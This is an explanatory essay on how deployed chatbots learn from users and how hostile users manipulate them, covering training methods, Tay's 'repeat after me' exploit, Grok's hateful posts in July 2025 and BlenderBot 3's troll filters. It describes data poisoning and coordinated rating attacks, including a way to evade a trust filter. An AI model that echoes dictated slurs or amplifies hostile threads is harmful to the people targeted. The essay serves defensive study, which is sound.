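# Users and adversaries steering the values of AI systems that learn from interaction

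## How deployed AI systems learn from the people who use them

An AI system that learns from interaction keeps changing after release because of what people do with it. Its users write messages, rate answers, and accept or discard suggestions. The developer turns some of that activity into training data or stored notes, which change how the system responds to later users. Developers have a good reason to work this way. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the technical report on a public research chatbot from Meta, argued that conversations with paid crowdworkers reflect the workers' instructions and probably miss what the public wants, which a public release can reveal. The report also noted that ordinary users may not care enough to give useful feedback and that some are hostile, as Microsoft found with its chatbot Tay in 2016.

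A system's "values" here are its stable tendencies to favour some answers over others across many situations. The word need not imply feelings or convictions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, distinguish these tendencies from what a model knows. A language model should know that half of all people hold some misconception, for example, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its answers on the subject. Training on feedback mostly aims to change what a model favours rather than what it knows. The distinction is not sharp, because feedback can also change which facts a model asserts.

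### Four channels

The simplest way to learn from users is imitation, in which the developer trains the model to produce the kind of text its users write. This suits systems in which both sides of a conversation play similar roles, and Shuster and colleagues credit it with large improvements in LIGHT, an earlier deployed system. It suits assistants poorly, because people who give an assistant orders do not want it to give them orders. Imitation also gives users the most control, because they write the text that the model learns to reproduce.

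Users give explicit ratings by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, picking one of two answers, or ranking several. They can only encourage or discourage what the model has already written. This limits their influence, though perhaps less than it seems, because they still choose the question and so influence which answers come up for rating.

Asking for ratings interrupts people, so developers also use ordinary behaviour as feedback. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the code editor Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. A model trained to maximise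 this reward will therefore show only suggestions that it estimates are above that threshold. The model trained with the real, more complicated scheme made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Cursor's engineers chose how to reward each user response, and a different threshold would have produced a model that made more or fewer suggestions from the same user behaviour.

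A user's follow-up message can serve as feedback, just as a click can. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for YES or NO only, gets a whole sentence and complains. Its method compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its original answer with and without the complaint in context, and training then discourages the words that the complaint made less probable. It is unclear how useful such signals are. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) collected feedback from two large sets of chat logs. Using the content of users' reactions, as well as whether they were positive or negative, improved performance on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones.

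The remaining channel stores facts and preferences about one person. When a message contains something to keep, BlenderBot 3 writes a one-line summary ("I have a black cat.") that it can retrieve in later replies. According to the software developer Simon Willison, ChatGPT's memory automatically brings in relevant details from summaries of earlier conversations. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that also keeps a list of numbers for each user and uses it to choose which stored notes to retrieve. The numbers shift towards the notes just used if the user's next message contains "thanks", and away from them if it contains "redo" or "incorrect".

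A system does not learn just by reading live posts or web pages, because its model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. When BlenderBot 3 needs outside information, it writes a search query, receives a set of documents, copies a relevant passage into the text it reads and composes a reply. If the page is taken away, it no longer influences the next reply. Someone who plants a false claim on a website can therefore change an answer without changing the model. Stored memories also add text to what the model reads, but they persist from one conversation to the next.

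### From a thumbs-up to a new version

When a user presses thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, the click goes into a log with the question and the answer, if the user's settings allow it. In ChatGPT, the setting that lets OpenAI train on conversations is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off by default for business and education plans, according to *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai about an investigation by the American outlet 404 Media.

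Developers then filter the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives an early and fairly detailed description of this step. The team removed near-duplicate prompts and personal information, and kept at most 200 prompts from any one user ID. That cap limits the influence of a single account, whether or not that was its purpose.

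In that project, users supplied only the questions. About 40 contractors judged the answers, and they agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time. Companies still pay people to do some of this work. The people in the 404 Media story score ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7, and a Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that contractors help improve the quality of the company's training data. But users now judge answers too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes thumbs ratings as one of the ways the company teaches its models to apply its written principles.

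What survives the filter is a preference label, a record that somebody liked an answer, disliked it, or preferred it to another. The classic next step is to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a question and an answer and returns a score. Say a person preferred answer A to answer B for question x. The developer adjusts the reward model r to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

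Under the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, the function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A, a one-point lead for A means about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. The loss is small when the reward model assigned high probability to the choices people made. Because only the difference between scores matters, the scores show which option people prefer and by how much, but not whether either option is good in absolute terms.

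The chatbot then writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, whose strength is written as β, keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. Commercial systems combine several such scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the considerations, and notes that their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour.

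Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. Write s(A) for the shift in answer A: the logarithm of its probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the frozen starting model. The shift is zero at the outset and positive once A has become more likely. DPO puts this quantity where the reward used to be:

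loss = −log σ( β·s(A) − β·s(B) )

Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks most wrongly.

DPO needs pairs, and a lone thumbs-up is not a pair. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a relative that takes single verdicts. (The initials stand for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose account of how people weigh gains and losses inspired it.) With its default weights, the loss for one rated answer y is:

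loss = 1 − σ( f·β·(s(y) − z) )

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and z is the average shift over the answers the model currently gives. A liked answer must therefore gain more than answers in general do, so raising all answers together achieves nothing. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and that in one test it still did so after they discarded 90% of the liked examples. Their labels came from research datasets, mostly by splitting preference pairs into one liked and one disliked answer, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well KTO learns from real users' clicks. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models that write code.

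Under KTO, a rating has almost no effect on training if the shift in the model's probability of giving that answer is already far above or far below the average. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this protects against mislabelled data, though it risks ignoring some hard but correct examples. The most influential ratings are those on answers whose shift is near the average, which the model could still easily come to favour or avoid.

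DPO can also turn a modest lean among raters into a near-uniform habit in the model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, the starting model gives both equally often, and β is 0.1. The model that best satisfies the DPO objective then favours A by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. Real training runs may stop well short of that optimum, but they push the model in the same direction. If the starting model had favoured B by more than 58 to 1, the optimal model would still favour B, despite the majority for A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that this can happen under DPO.

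Before releasing a new version, OpenAI says it tests the model on fixed sets of questions, has experienced staff try it, and runs safety checks. It then trials the version with a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. If the results look good, the version goes out to everyone. User approval can therefore influence a new version twice, as something the model trains on and as part of the evidence for releasing it. This makes the trial poorly suited to catching a fault that users like.

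### How fast, and for whom

Most developers update their systems in batches. BlenderBot 3's makers described it as learning continually, but explained in a footnote that they train it in successive large batches. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year. Jain writes that most providers of language models train on static data or paid labels and release a new model every few months.

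Cursor is much faster, with a cycle of release and data collection for its suggestion model that takes one and a half to two hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for the company's coding agent. Each round collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from real use, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and runs automatic tests. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. It updates this often because the training method works best on data from the current model, not an older one. In a comparison on live users, edits by the updated agent stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

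There is less evidence for near-continuous updating of general chatbots. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for deployed models that keep learning from their own conversations, but its experiments used a fixed dataset. An update every few months gives people time to check the data and the candidate model for safety problems, while a five-hour cycle leaves most of that work to automatic tests and later monitoring. However, a developer with a fast cycle can correct a mistake within hours.

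Whom a change affects depends on where it is stored. ChatGPT and Cursor's agent each use a shared model, one set of learned parameters that serves all users, so a change to it also affects people who never gave feedback. A saved memory or a personal list of numbers changes the system for only one person. Intermediate arrangements are also possible. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Cursor's agent for particular organisations. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, users with similar tastes gradually develop similar lists of numbers, much as in a film recommender, although each user's list is stored separately.

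Many users can push a shared model in the same direction without coordinating. Averaging their feedback removes individual quirks but not a bias that most of them share, such as a liking for answers that agree with them. Coordinated groups create a shared bias on purpose by agreeing in advance what to write or how to rate. Developers have tended to assume that a lone adversary among millions of users has no noticeable effect. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) dispute that assumption in *LLM Hypnosis*. In their experiments, a few hundred interactions of a kind open to any single user were enough to change what a model told everybody else.

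## Public chatbots that repeated what hostile users fed them

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because of its racist posts. Many of the worst posts seem to have come from a function that repeated text on request. There is little evidence for the common account that hostile users taught Tay to be racist.

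A hostile user's words or views can get into a chatbot's output in three ways. An echo copies the user's text, whatever it says. In context-driven behaviour, the system composes its own reply but takes its tone or content from text in its current input, such as earlier posts in a thread. Learning changes something the system keeps, such as its parameters or a store of past replies, so hostile input can affect replies to people who never saw it. In principle, a tester could separate learning from the other two by asking a neutral question from a fresh account before and after the abuse. The answer would change only if the system had learned from the abuse and applied what it learned across accounts. Nobody seems to have published such a test for Tay.

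### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft's research division and Bing team built Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old girl, to amuse Americans aged 18 to 24. It ran on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. It answered every message, played games and commented on photographs. Its style came from young people's online chatter and material by improvisational comedians. On launch day, Kati London, who led its development, told BuzzFeed News that "Tay definitely has positions on things."

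Microsoft was vague about how Tay learned. London said that the more a person talked to Tay, the more appropriate and relevant its replies to that person would become. She would not explain how, calling it "part of the special sauce". Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. Both statements describe personalisation, which need not affect Tay's replies to anyone else. A spokesperson also said that Microsoft would develop the experience based on what it saw in people's chats, but that could mean engineers changing the system by hand. None of these statements shows that one user's messages changed Tay's replies to another.

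Tay posted its first tweet on the morning of Wednesday 23 March. The most detailed timeline of what followed comes from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He gives clock times without a time zone. At 11:00 someone started a thread about Tay on /pol/, the politics section of the anonymous message board 4chan, whose users enjoy provoking people. They goaded Tay more or less at random for almost six hours, and Thomas found no sign that they understood how it worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by chance that the phrase "repeat after me" made Tay post whatever came next. Five minutes later someone posted instructions and a demonstration on /pol/.

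The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets and signed off just past midnight, saying it needed sleep. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) gives a total of about 93,000 tweets over sixteen hours online. Neff and Nagy counted in late April, so their lower figure may reflect Microsoft's deletions. Over sixteen hours, either total averages roughly a hundred tweets a minute.

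On Thursday, Microsoft deleted offensive tweets and told reporters, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". WBOI (2016), an American public radio station, reported that a later statement instead blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday the head of Microsoft Research, Peter Lee, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the company's main public account of the incident. Lee wrote that his team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. He said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, and called the failure to prepare for it a critical oversight. The Next Web noted in *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) that he did not say what the vulnerability was.

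In two days, Microsoft gave two explanations, first that the chatbot was learning and then that users had exploited a weakness. It published no technical account that would show which was right. The /pol/ threads support the claim that users coordinated, at least in the sense that one person posted a method for others to use.

Tay came back briefly on 30 March. Microsoft had released it by accident during testing, according to an archived article in the AI Incident Database. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) described it as stuck in a loop and talking to itself. The article reported a tweet about smoking drugs in front of the police but none of the earlier racism. The absence of racist tweets is only weak evidence against lasting damage, because Microsoft may have restored an earlier version.

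### Dictation and unprompted remarks

There is a strong case that Tay was repeating users' words. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the security writer Davi Ottenheimer described how this worked. A user typed "repeat after me", Tay agreed, the user typed something offensive and Tay posted it. The user then took a screenshot of only Tay's post, which made the remark look spontaneous. Ottenheimer says he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that users had almost always dictated the objectionable ones. He published only a small sample, which he describes as non-random, so others cannot check the proportion. But The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were copied from users.

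Thomas at first believed that the dictated text also entered Tay's language system and resurfaced later. He retracted this within hours, after searching for later uses of the text and finding none. A search of public tweets could easily miss a paraphrase and could not cover private chats on Kik or GroupMe. His retraction still matters, because reuse of dictated text would have been the clearest sign of learning.

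Tay also made offensive remarks that no user had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) cited this reply as one that nobody had dictated, and The Verge took remarks like it as a sign that Tay was absorbing some of the abuse. Thomas offers a more mundane explanation. A program that joins associated words in a stock sentence pattern could link atheism, totalitarianism and Hitler using only the text it had at launch. He suggests that the same pattern might have produced a harmless line about learning religion from Jesus if the question had been about Christianity.

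Thomas's reading seems more likely, though it is still a guess. Tay had material about Hitler before its public release. When the BuzzFeed News reporter, who had a week's early access, asked whether it would kill Hitler as a baby, it answered "Of course". The Gervais reply also contains no political point that a troll would obviously have wanted to teach.

Tay's other unprompted remarks were too contradictory to form a new outlook. Within fifteen hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also tweeted "i love feminism now". It praised Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known transgender woman, in one reply and insulted her in another. If all of Tay's replies drew on the same set of values, steady pressure on those values should have pushed the replies in one direction. The contradictions fit better with a system that picked up cues from each question or drew on a mixed store of text, although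 noisy learning could also produce them.

The clearest change in Tay's behaviour that day went against the trolls. Tay first gave a seemingly supportive reply when asked about Gamergate, an online campaign associated with the harassment of women in the games industry. Later it sent several people nearly identical messages condemning the campaign and affirming equality. The Washington Post suspected that Microsoft's staff had stepped in, while Thomas attributes the messages to an anti-trolling rule. On either account, people at Microsoft wrote the condemnation. The messages also show that Tay had some filtering, contrary to early reports that it had none.

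Tay could have learned from users quickly in at least one way. Neff and Nagy describe Tay and its Chinese predecessor XiaoIce as programs that store past conversations, search them for similar exchanges and rank the possible answers. Microsoft never said whether Tay added new conversations to that store, but if it did, a phrase from one user could have appeared in a reply to another without any retraining.

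The origin of "repeat after me" is also uncertain. In a follow-up post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas traced it to ALICE, an open-source chatbot with hand-written reply rules. ALICE had a rule for "repeat after me", but one version responded by refusing to play word games and another responded with only dots. The command that made ALICE copy text was "repeat this". The similarity between the two chatbots is therefore suggestive at best, and Thomas had no access to Tay's code.

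Thomas quotes a hobbyist whose own chatbot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. The hobbyist searched his logs and traced the change to one vitriolic user. The bot's racist remarks became less frequent as it took in more language, but it still made them occasionally months later. This is an anecdote from an internet forum, but unlike the Tay record, it includes an identified source and an effect that outlasted the conversation.

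### XiaoIce and the question of blame

Microsoft had reason to expect a better reception for Tay, since its chatbot XiaoIce, released in China in 2014, had been a success that Lee wrote the company hoped to repeat. By 2016 XiaoIce had 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations, mainly on the social platforms Weibo and WeChat. Many users treated it as a sympathetic listener. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* notes that some press coverage called it the "nicer" or "kinder" bot.

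Neff and Nagy argue that functionally similar code behaved well in one setting and badly in another, so the code alone cannot explain what happened. They note that the Chinese networks were less public. This fits the echo account well, because users have less reason to dictate a slur to a bot when few people will see the result. The comparison is loose, however, because the two bots had different data and different users, and Microsoft had already had about two years to find XiaoIce's faults. It is also unclear whether XiaoIce would have obeyed a "repeat after me" command.

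Neff and Nagy studied how people saw Tay by collecting 1,000 tweets by different users who had commented on its actions or personality. They found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim that reflected the worst of humanity, and others saw it as a threat that foreshadowed machines out of control. Neff and Nagy find both views unsatisfying because the first attributes all the agency to the users and the second to the technology. They propose "symbiotic agency", meaning that Tay's conduct came from its design and its users together. This is a fair description, but it leaves open who should have acted differently and how.

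In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions, and argue that its developers carry "an additional burden of care". Ordinary software is fixed at release, so someone can usually trace an error to the code. Learning software keeps changing, so its developers cannot be confident about what it will do. They should expect surprises, and not knowing how a program will behave does not excuse them. Miller and colleagues want developers to control the first learning environment, be open about what they do not know, and test and filter more than they would for other software. They also call for better regulation, including something like the ethics boards that review experiments on people.

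This argument assumes that Tay's users changed it by teaching it. If most of the damage instead came from a command that made Tay repeat anything users typed, unpredictability was not the main problem. The command's behavior was predictable, and ordinary testing should have caught the fault. Microsoft would then be more responsible, if anything, because the fault was easier to find.

Miller and colleagues say that, at a minimum, people should have monitored Tay during at least its first day, which would have kept the offensive posts from the public and left the attackers unsure whether they had succeeded. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reports that the entrepreneur Azeem Azhar made a similar proposal at the time and accepted that it would slow replies. Such monitoring looks feasible. If Tay sent a hundred tweets a minute and each took five seconds to review, eight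 or nine reviewers working at once could have kept up on average, though not at peak times.

Much of the early criticism concerned Microsoft's failure to expect abuse on a platform known for it. Zoe Quinn, a game developer whom Tay insulted after another user prompted it, said that designers must ask how others could use their product to hurt someone. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, agreed that Microsoft should have known better, but credited the company for taking responsibility.

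### Grok in July 2025

Nine years later Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, produced posts that looked much like Tay's. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". X users had again helped provoke the posts, but xAI's explanation was much more specific than Microsoft's and did not involve learning.

According to xAI's statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought back a set of outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said the fault was in code "upstream" of the bot and was independent of the underlying language model, a sentence that Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown* also quotes. In other words, the code had changed the text that the model received along with each user's post,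 but the model's parameters were the same.

xAI says it found the cause through ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see which part matters. It named three passages. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third asked for engaging, human-sounding replies that did not repeat what the original post had already said.

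The instruction about tone let hostile users draw hateful replies from Grok, which read the earlier posts in a thread before replying. Each reply then became part of the thread, where it could influence the next one. xAI said the instructions had led Grok to "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech in the same thread. This behaviour builds up in the thread's text, so a new thread would start without it, though within a single thread the build-up can look like learning.

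Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and so open to manipulation. This fits the replies to people who were baiting the bot, but Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. xAI itself had also given Grok the instruction to be unafraid of causing offence, which had nothing to do with compliance. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, adds that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had updated Grok's public instructions to tell it not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders cannot easily separate the effect of that change from that of the outdated lines, and xAI's statement gives no figures from its ablations.

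The effect of the instructions could not be entirely "independent of the language model", because instructions can only draw out what a model is able and inclined to write. Another model given the same three passages might have matched a user's slang and still declined to praise Hitler. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably played a role, along with the material it gathers. xAI may well be right about what changed on 7 July, but its account may not fully explain why the change had such an extreme effect.

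### What to repair

Echoing is the easiest fault to fix because the model has nothing to unlearn. The developer can stop it at once by removing the copying function or passing its output through the same filter as everything else. Retraining Tay on cleaner conversations would have achieved little if users could still make it copy them with "repeat after me".

xAI's remedy was nearly as quick. It removed the outdated code, restructured the system around it and published the new instructions so that outsiders could read them. Since instructions apply to every conversation as soon as they go live, a developer can undo a bad one for everybody at the same speed. But the same property makes a careless edit dangerous, and a developer would do well to test changes to instructions against hostile threads before release, much as it tests a new model. Removing the lines also leaves the model's underlying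 readiness to write such posts where it was. If that readiness is part of the problem, another instruction or a clever user may bring it out again.

Learned behaviour is harder to remove, because blocking the hostile users does not undo what the system has already learned. Miller and colleagues note that developers of neural networks may not know which part of the network produces a given behaviour, let alone how to change it immediately. A developer can return to a version saved before the abuse, but this loses anything useful the system has learned since. The developer can instead find the bad examples and retrain without them, which requires logs that connect what users sent to what the system learned from. The hobbyist had such logs and could name the user responsible, but he chose to leave the bot running so that other people's conversations would dilute the damage. This took months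 and did not entirely work.

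## Separating helpful users from trolls

A developer that wants to learn from the public can try to remove hostile contributions before training on the rest, but it first has to work out which users to trust. Meta made the best-documented attempt at this with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it put online for the public in August 2022. It published the conversations, the users' ratings and its experiments with filters. The models are long outdated, but most of the difficulties Meta's researchers ran into would arise with any model.

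### Who talked to BlenderBot 3

BlenderBot 3's users were adults in the United States who had agreed to let Meta release their conversations. They could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any reply and, after a thumbs-down, pick a reason such as "off topic" or "nonsensical". *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 of these conversations from the first three and a half months. About 31% of users gave feedback, and 19% of conversations contained at least one rating.

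Xu and colleagues describe about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic, but this number depends heavily on how they define adversarial. They counted a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which gives 60,128 conversations, or 26%. In a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, one flagged message is enough. With a cut-off of 1%, the share would be 47%. Publicity mattered too. A small advertising trial before the launch drew far fewer hostile conversations than the period after journalists and social media users took an interest.

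Crowdworkers judged 75% of users' messages to be good in standard conversations, compared with 46% in adversarial ones. Shuster and colleagues also noticed that people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another. If this pattern holds, a developer can use a person's other messages to judge a doubtful one.

People who were rude to the bot could still rate its replies honestly. Crowdworkers approved of 90% of the replies that users liked, and 81% of those liked in adversarial conversations. But they also approved of 82.5% of the replies that nobody had rated, so a like added only about seven percentage points. Dislikes were more informative but still noisy, since crowdworkers approved of 38% of the replies that users had marked off topic and 53% of those marked nonsensical.

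An earlier comparison by Shuster and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with 70% of likes and 79% of dislikes. It used a smaller model and counted a reply as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, whereas Xu and colleagues took a majority vote. The earlier rule lowers agreement with likes and raises agreement with dislikes, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

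### Scoring messages and people

It is hard to test a filter on real conversations, because nobody knows for certain which ratings were dishonest. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, therefore built a benchmark called SafetyMix, in which they controlled the dishonesty themselves. Each simulated user supplies some messages and labels each one safe or unsafe. The task is to train a classifier on these labels that can then judge new messages correctly. The messages came from crowdworkers, and the researchers falsified the labels according to the type of user:

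- Helpers send ordinary messages and label them correctly.
- Part-time trolls send ordinary messages and flip 80% of the labels.
- Master trolls also flip 80%, but their messages are hard to judge, such as an insult that contains no swear words.
- Lazy trolls label at random 80% of the time.
- Safe trolls call everything safe, and unsafe trolls call everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls send only unsafe messages that are hard to spot, and call all of them safe.

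In each test, half the users were helpers and half were trolls of a single type, so about 40% of all labels were false in the tests with part-time trolls.

The simplest filter removes individual examples. It divides the training data into several parts and, for each part, trains a model on the others and uses it to predict the labels in that part. Each part is held out because a model that had already trained on a false label might reproduce it. The filter then deletes every example where the user's label disagrees with the prediction. (A variant flips the label instead.) A model trained on the remaining examples cleans the validation data, which developers use to decide when to stop training, and the final classifier learns from the data that is left.

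Removal by user starts with the same predictions but counts the disagreements for each person. If the share exceeds a chosen threshold, the filter discards everything that person supplied. The combined method first drops the users with too many disagreements, then deletes individual doubtful examples from everyone else.

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer approach, which gives each example a trust score:

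score = α·f + (1 − α)·g

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over the same user's other examples. The weight α ranges from 0, where the score depends only on g, to 1, where it depends only on f. The filter removes examples that score below a threshold.

Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5. Ana and Ben each label a borderline message "safe", and the model gives a 40% chance that it is safe, so f is 0.4 for both labels. Removal by example would delete both. But f averages 0.9 for Ana's other labels, so her label scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 and stays. Ben's other three labels have f values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, which average 0.4, so his label scores 0.40 and is removed. His one good label, with an f of 0.9, stays because the other three average 0.23 and its score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 0.57. Removal by user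 would probably have deleted it along with his other labels.

The table shows the final classifier's error rate in Ju and colleagues' tests, with errors on safe and unsafe messages weighted equally. The "oracle" is a filter that knows which examples the trolls corrupted, so its error rate is roughly the best a filter could achieve.

| Users mixed with helpers | No filter | By example | By user | Combined | Soft score | Oracle |
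|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Part-time trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that methods which consider the user work best. The combined method did, but removal by user alone did worse than removal by example against part-time trolls. Removing a part-time troll discards the 20% of their labels that are correct, and removing a helper wrongly classified as a troll discards everything they contributed. Against part-time trolls, the combined method caught 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples.

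Each run used just 200 training messages from around 20 users, about ten per user, so losing good data did a lot of harm. A service with millions of users could discard whole accounts much more freely, and removal by user might work better there.

### Trolls who agree with one another

None of the six methods that Ju and colleagues tried against gaslight trolls did better than no filter. Five did worse, and the sixth, which blends each user's label with the model's own prediction during training, matched the unfiltered result.

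The likely reason is that no user in the mix labels disguised insults correctly. Helpers send ordinary messages, so every disguised insult in the training data comes from a gaslight troll and is labelled "safe". A model trained on the other trolls' messages learns that disguised insults are safe, so its predictions match the labels of the troll whose data the filter set aside. Each f is high, so the troll's average is high too, and labelling consistently helps the troll. Helpers' scores may even fall, because a misled model's predictions are more likely to contradict their correct "unsafe" labels.

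The detection figures mostly support this account. Removal by example caught 12% of the gaslight examples, and most of the examples it deleted were legitimate. The soft score caught 7%. Removal by user fits less well. It caught 63% of the gaslight examples and deleted nothing else, yet it produced the worst classifier. Ju and colleagues do not explain this.

A reference that trolls cannot influence should help separate them from helpful users. Ju and colleagues came close to testing this on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3 users. They scored the messages with an existing safety classifier, which had not been trained on those users' data, and had crowdworkers decide which messages were bad. Averaging scores over a user's other messages identified the bad ones more accurately than scoring each message alone. But the task was to find users who write bad messages, so the result is little evidence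 about polite users who give false ratings.

### What BlenderBot 3x gained

Xu and colleagues filtered BlenderBot 3's real ratings by user while building its successor, BlenderBot 3x. They trained a reward model to predict whether people would call a reply good. Trained on all the users' ratings, it was right 80.7% of the time, and filtering raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8%, although users supplied about four times as many ratings. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworker-trained model, because crowdworkers also labelled the test examples.

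Filtering may have helped only slightly for at least two reasons. The ratings may have already been mostly honest, and there were few ratings by which to judge each person. Conversations with any ratings contained only two or three on average, while SafetyMix gave each user about ten labels.

The team then used a reward model, trained on users' ratings, crowdworkers' labels and existing safety datasets, to sort BlenderBot 3's past replies into good and bad. The reward model and a separate safety classifier supplied the labels for three rounds of training, which made good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. The team also discarded approved examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the new model's replies to be good, compared with 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's. Members of the public liked 3.5% of the new model's replies and 2.1% of BlenderBot 3's, and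 they disliked slightly fewer of the new model's.

This is good evidence that a developer can improve a chatbot with data from an open public, at least with paid labels to help sort it. It does not show how much the user filter contributed, because the comparison tests the whole training method at once. In experiments on a smaller version of the model, training on all of users' messages made replies worse on the team's automatic measures. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gave mixed results, but using a reward model to label many more replies helped considerably.

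The 94.4% figure is also weak evidence about hostile users, since it comes from 213 conversations that the researchers selected because the preceding messages were safe. They also tested the smaller model on hostile conversations, where the thumbs-based training did not make it safer. In the most hostile group, 59.8% of its replies were safe, compared with 64.2% before the training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model's scores reflected many things besides safety, and that some of the approved replies may have been unsafe. Adding examples written to teach the model to change the subject after unsafe messages, but not after safe ones, raised the share of safe replies in the most hostile group to 99.6%.

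Neither study tested people who knew about the filter and adapted to it. In the example above, Ana's good record would get her label past the filter even if the model gave it only a 20% chance of being right, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. A patient attacker could build such a record with honest ratings, then use it to get false ratings accepted on the few topics that matter to them. A cap on ratings per account would limit the damage, though the attacker could open more accounts.

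### Rating the raters in preference data

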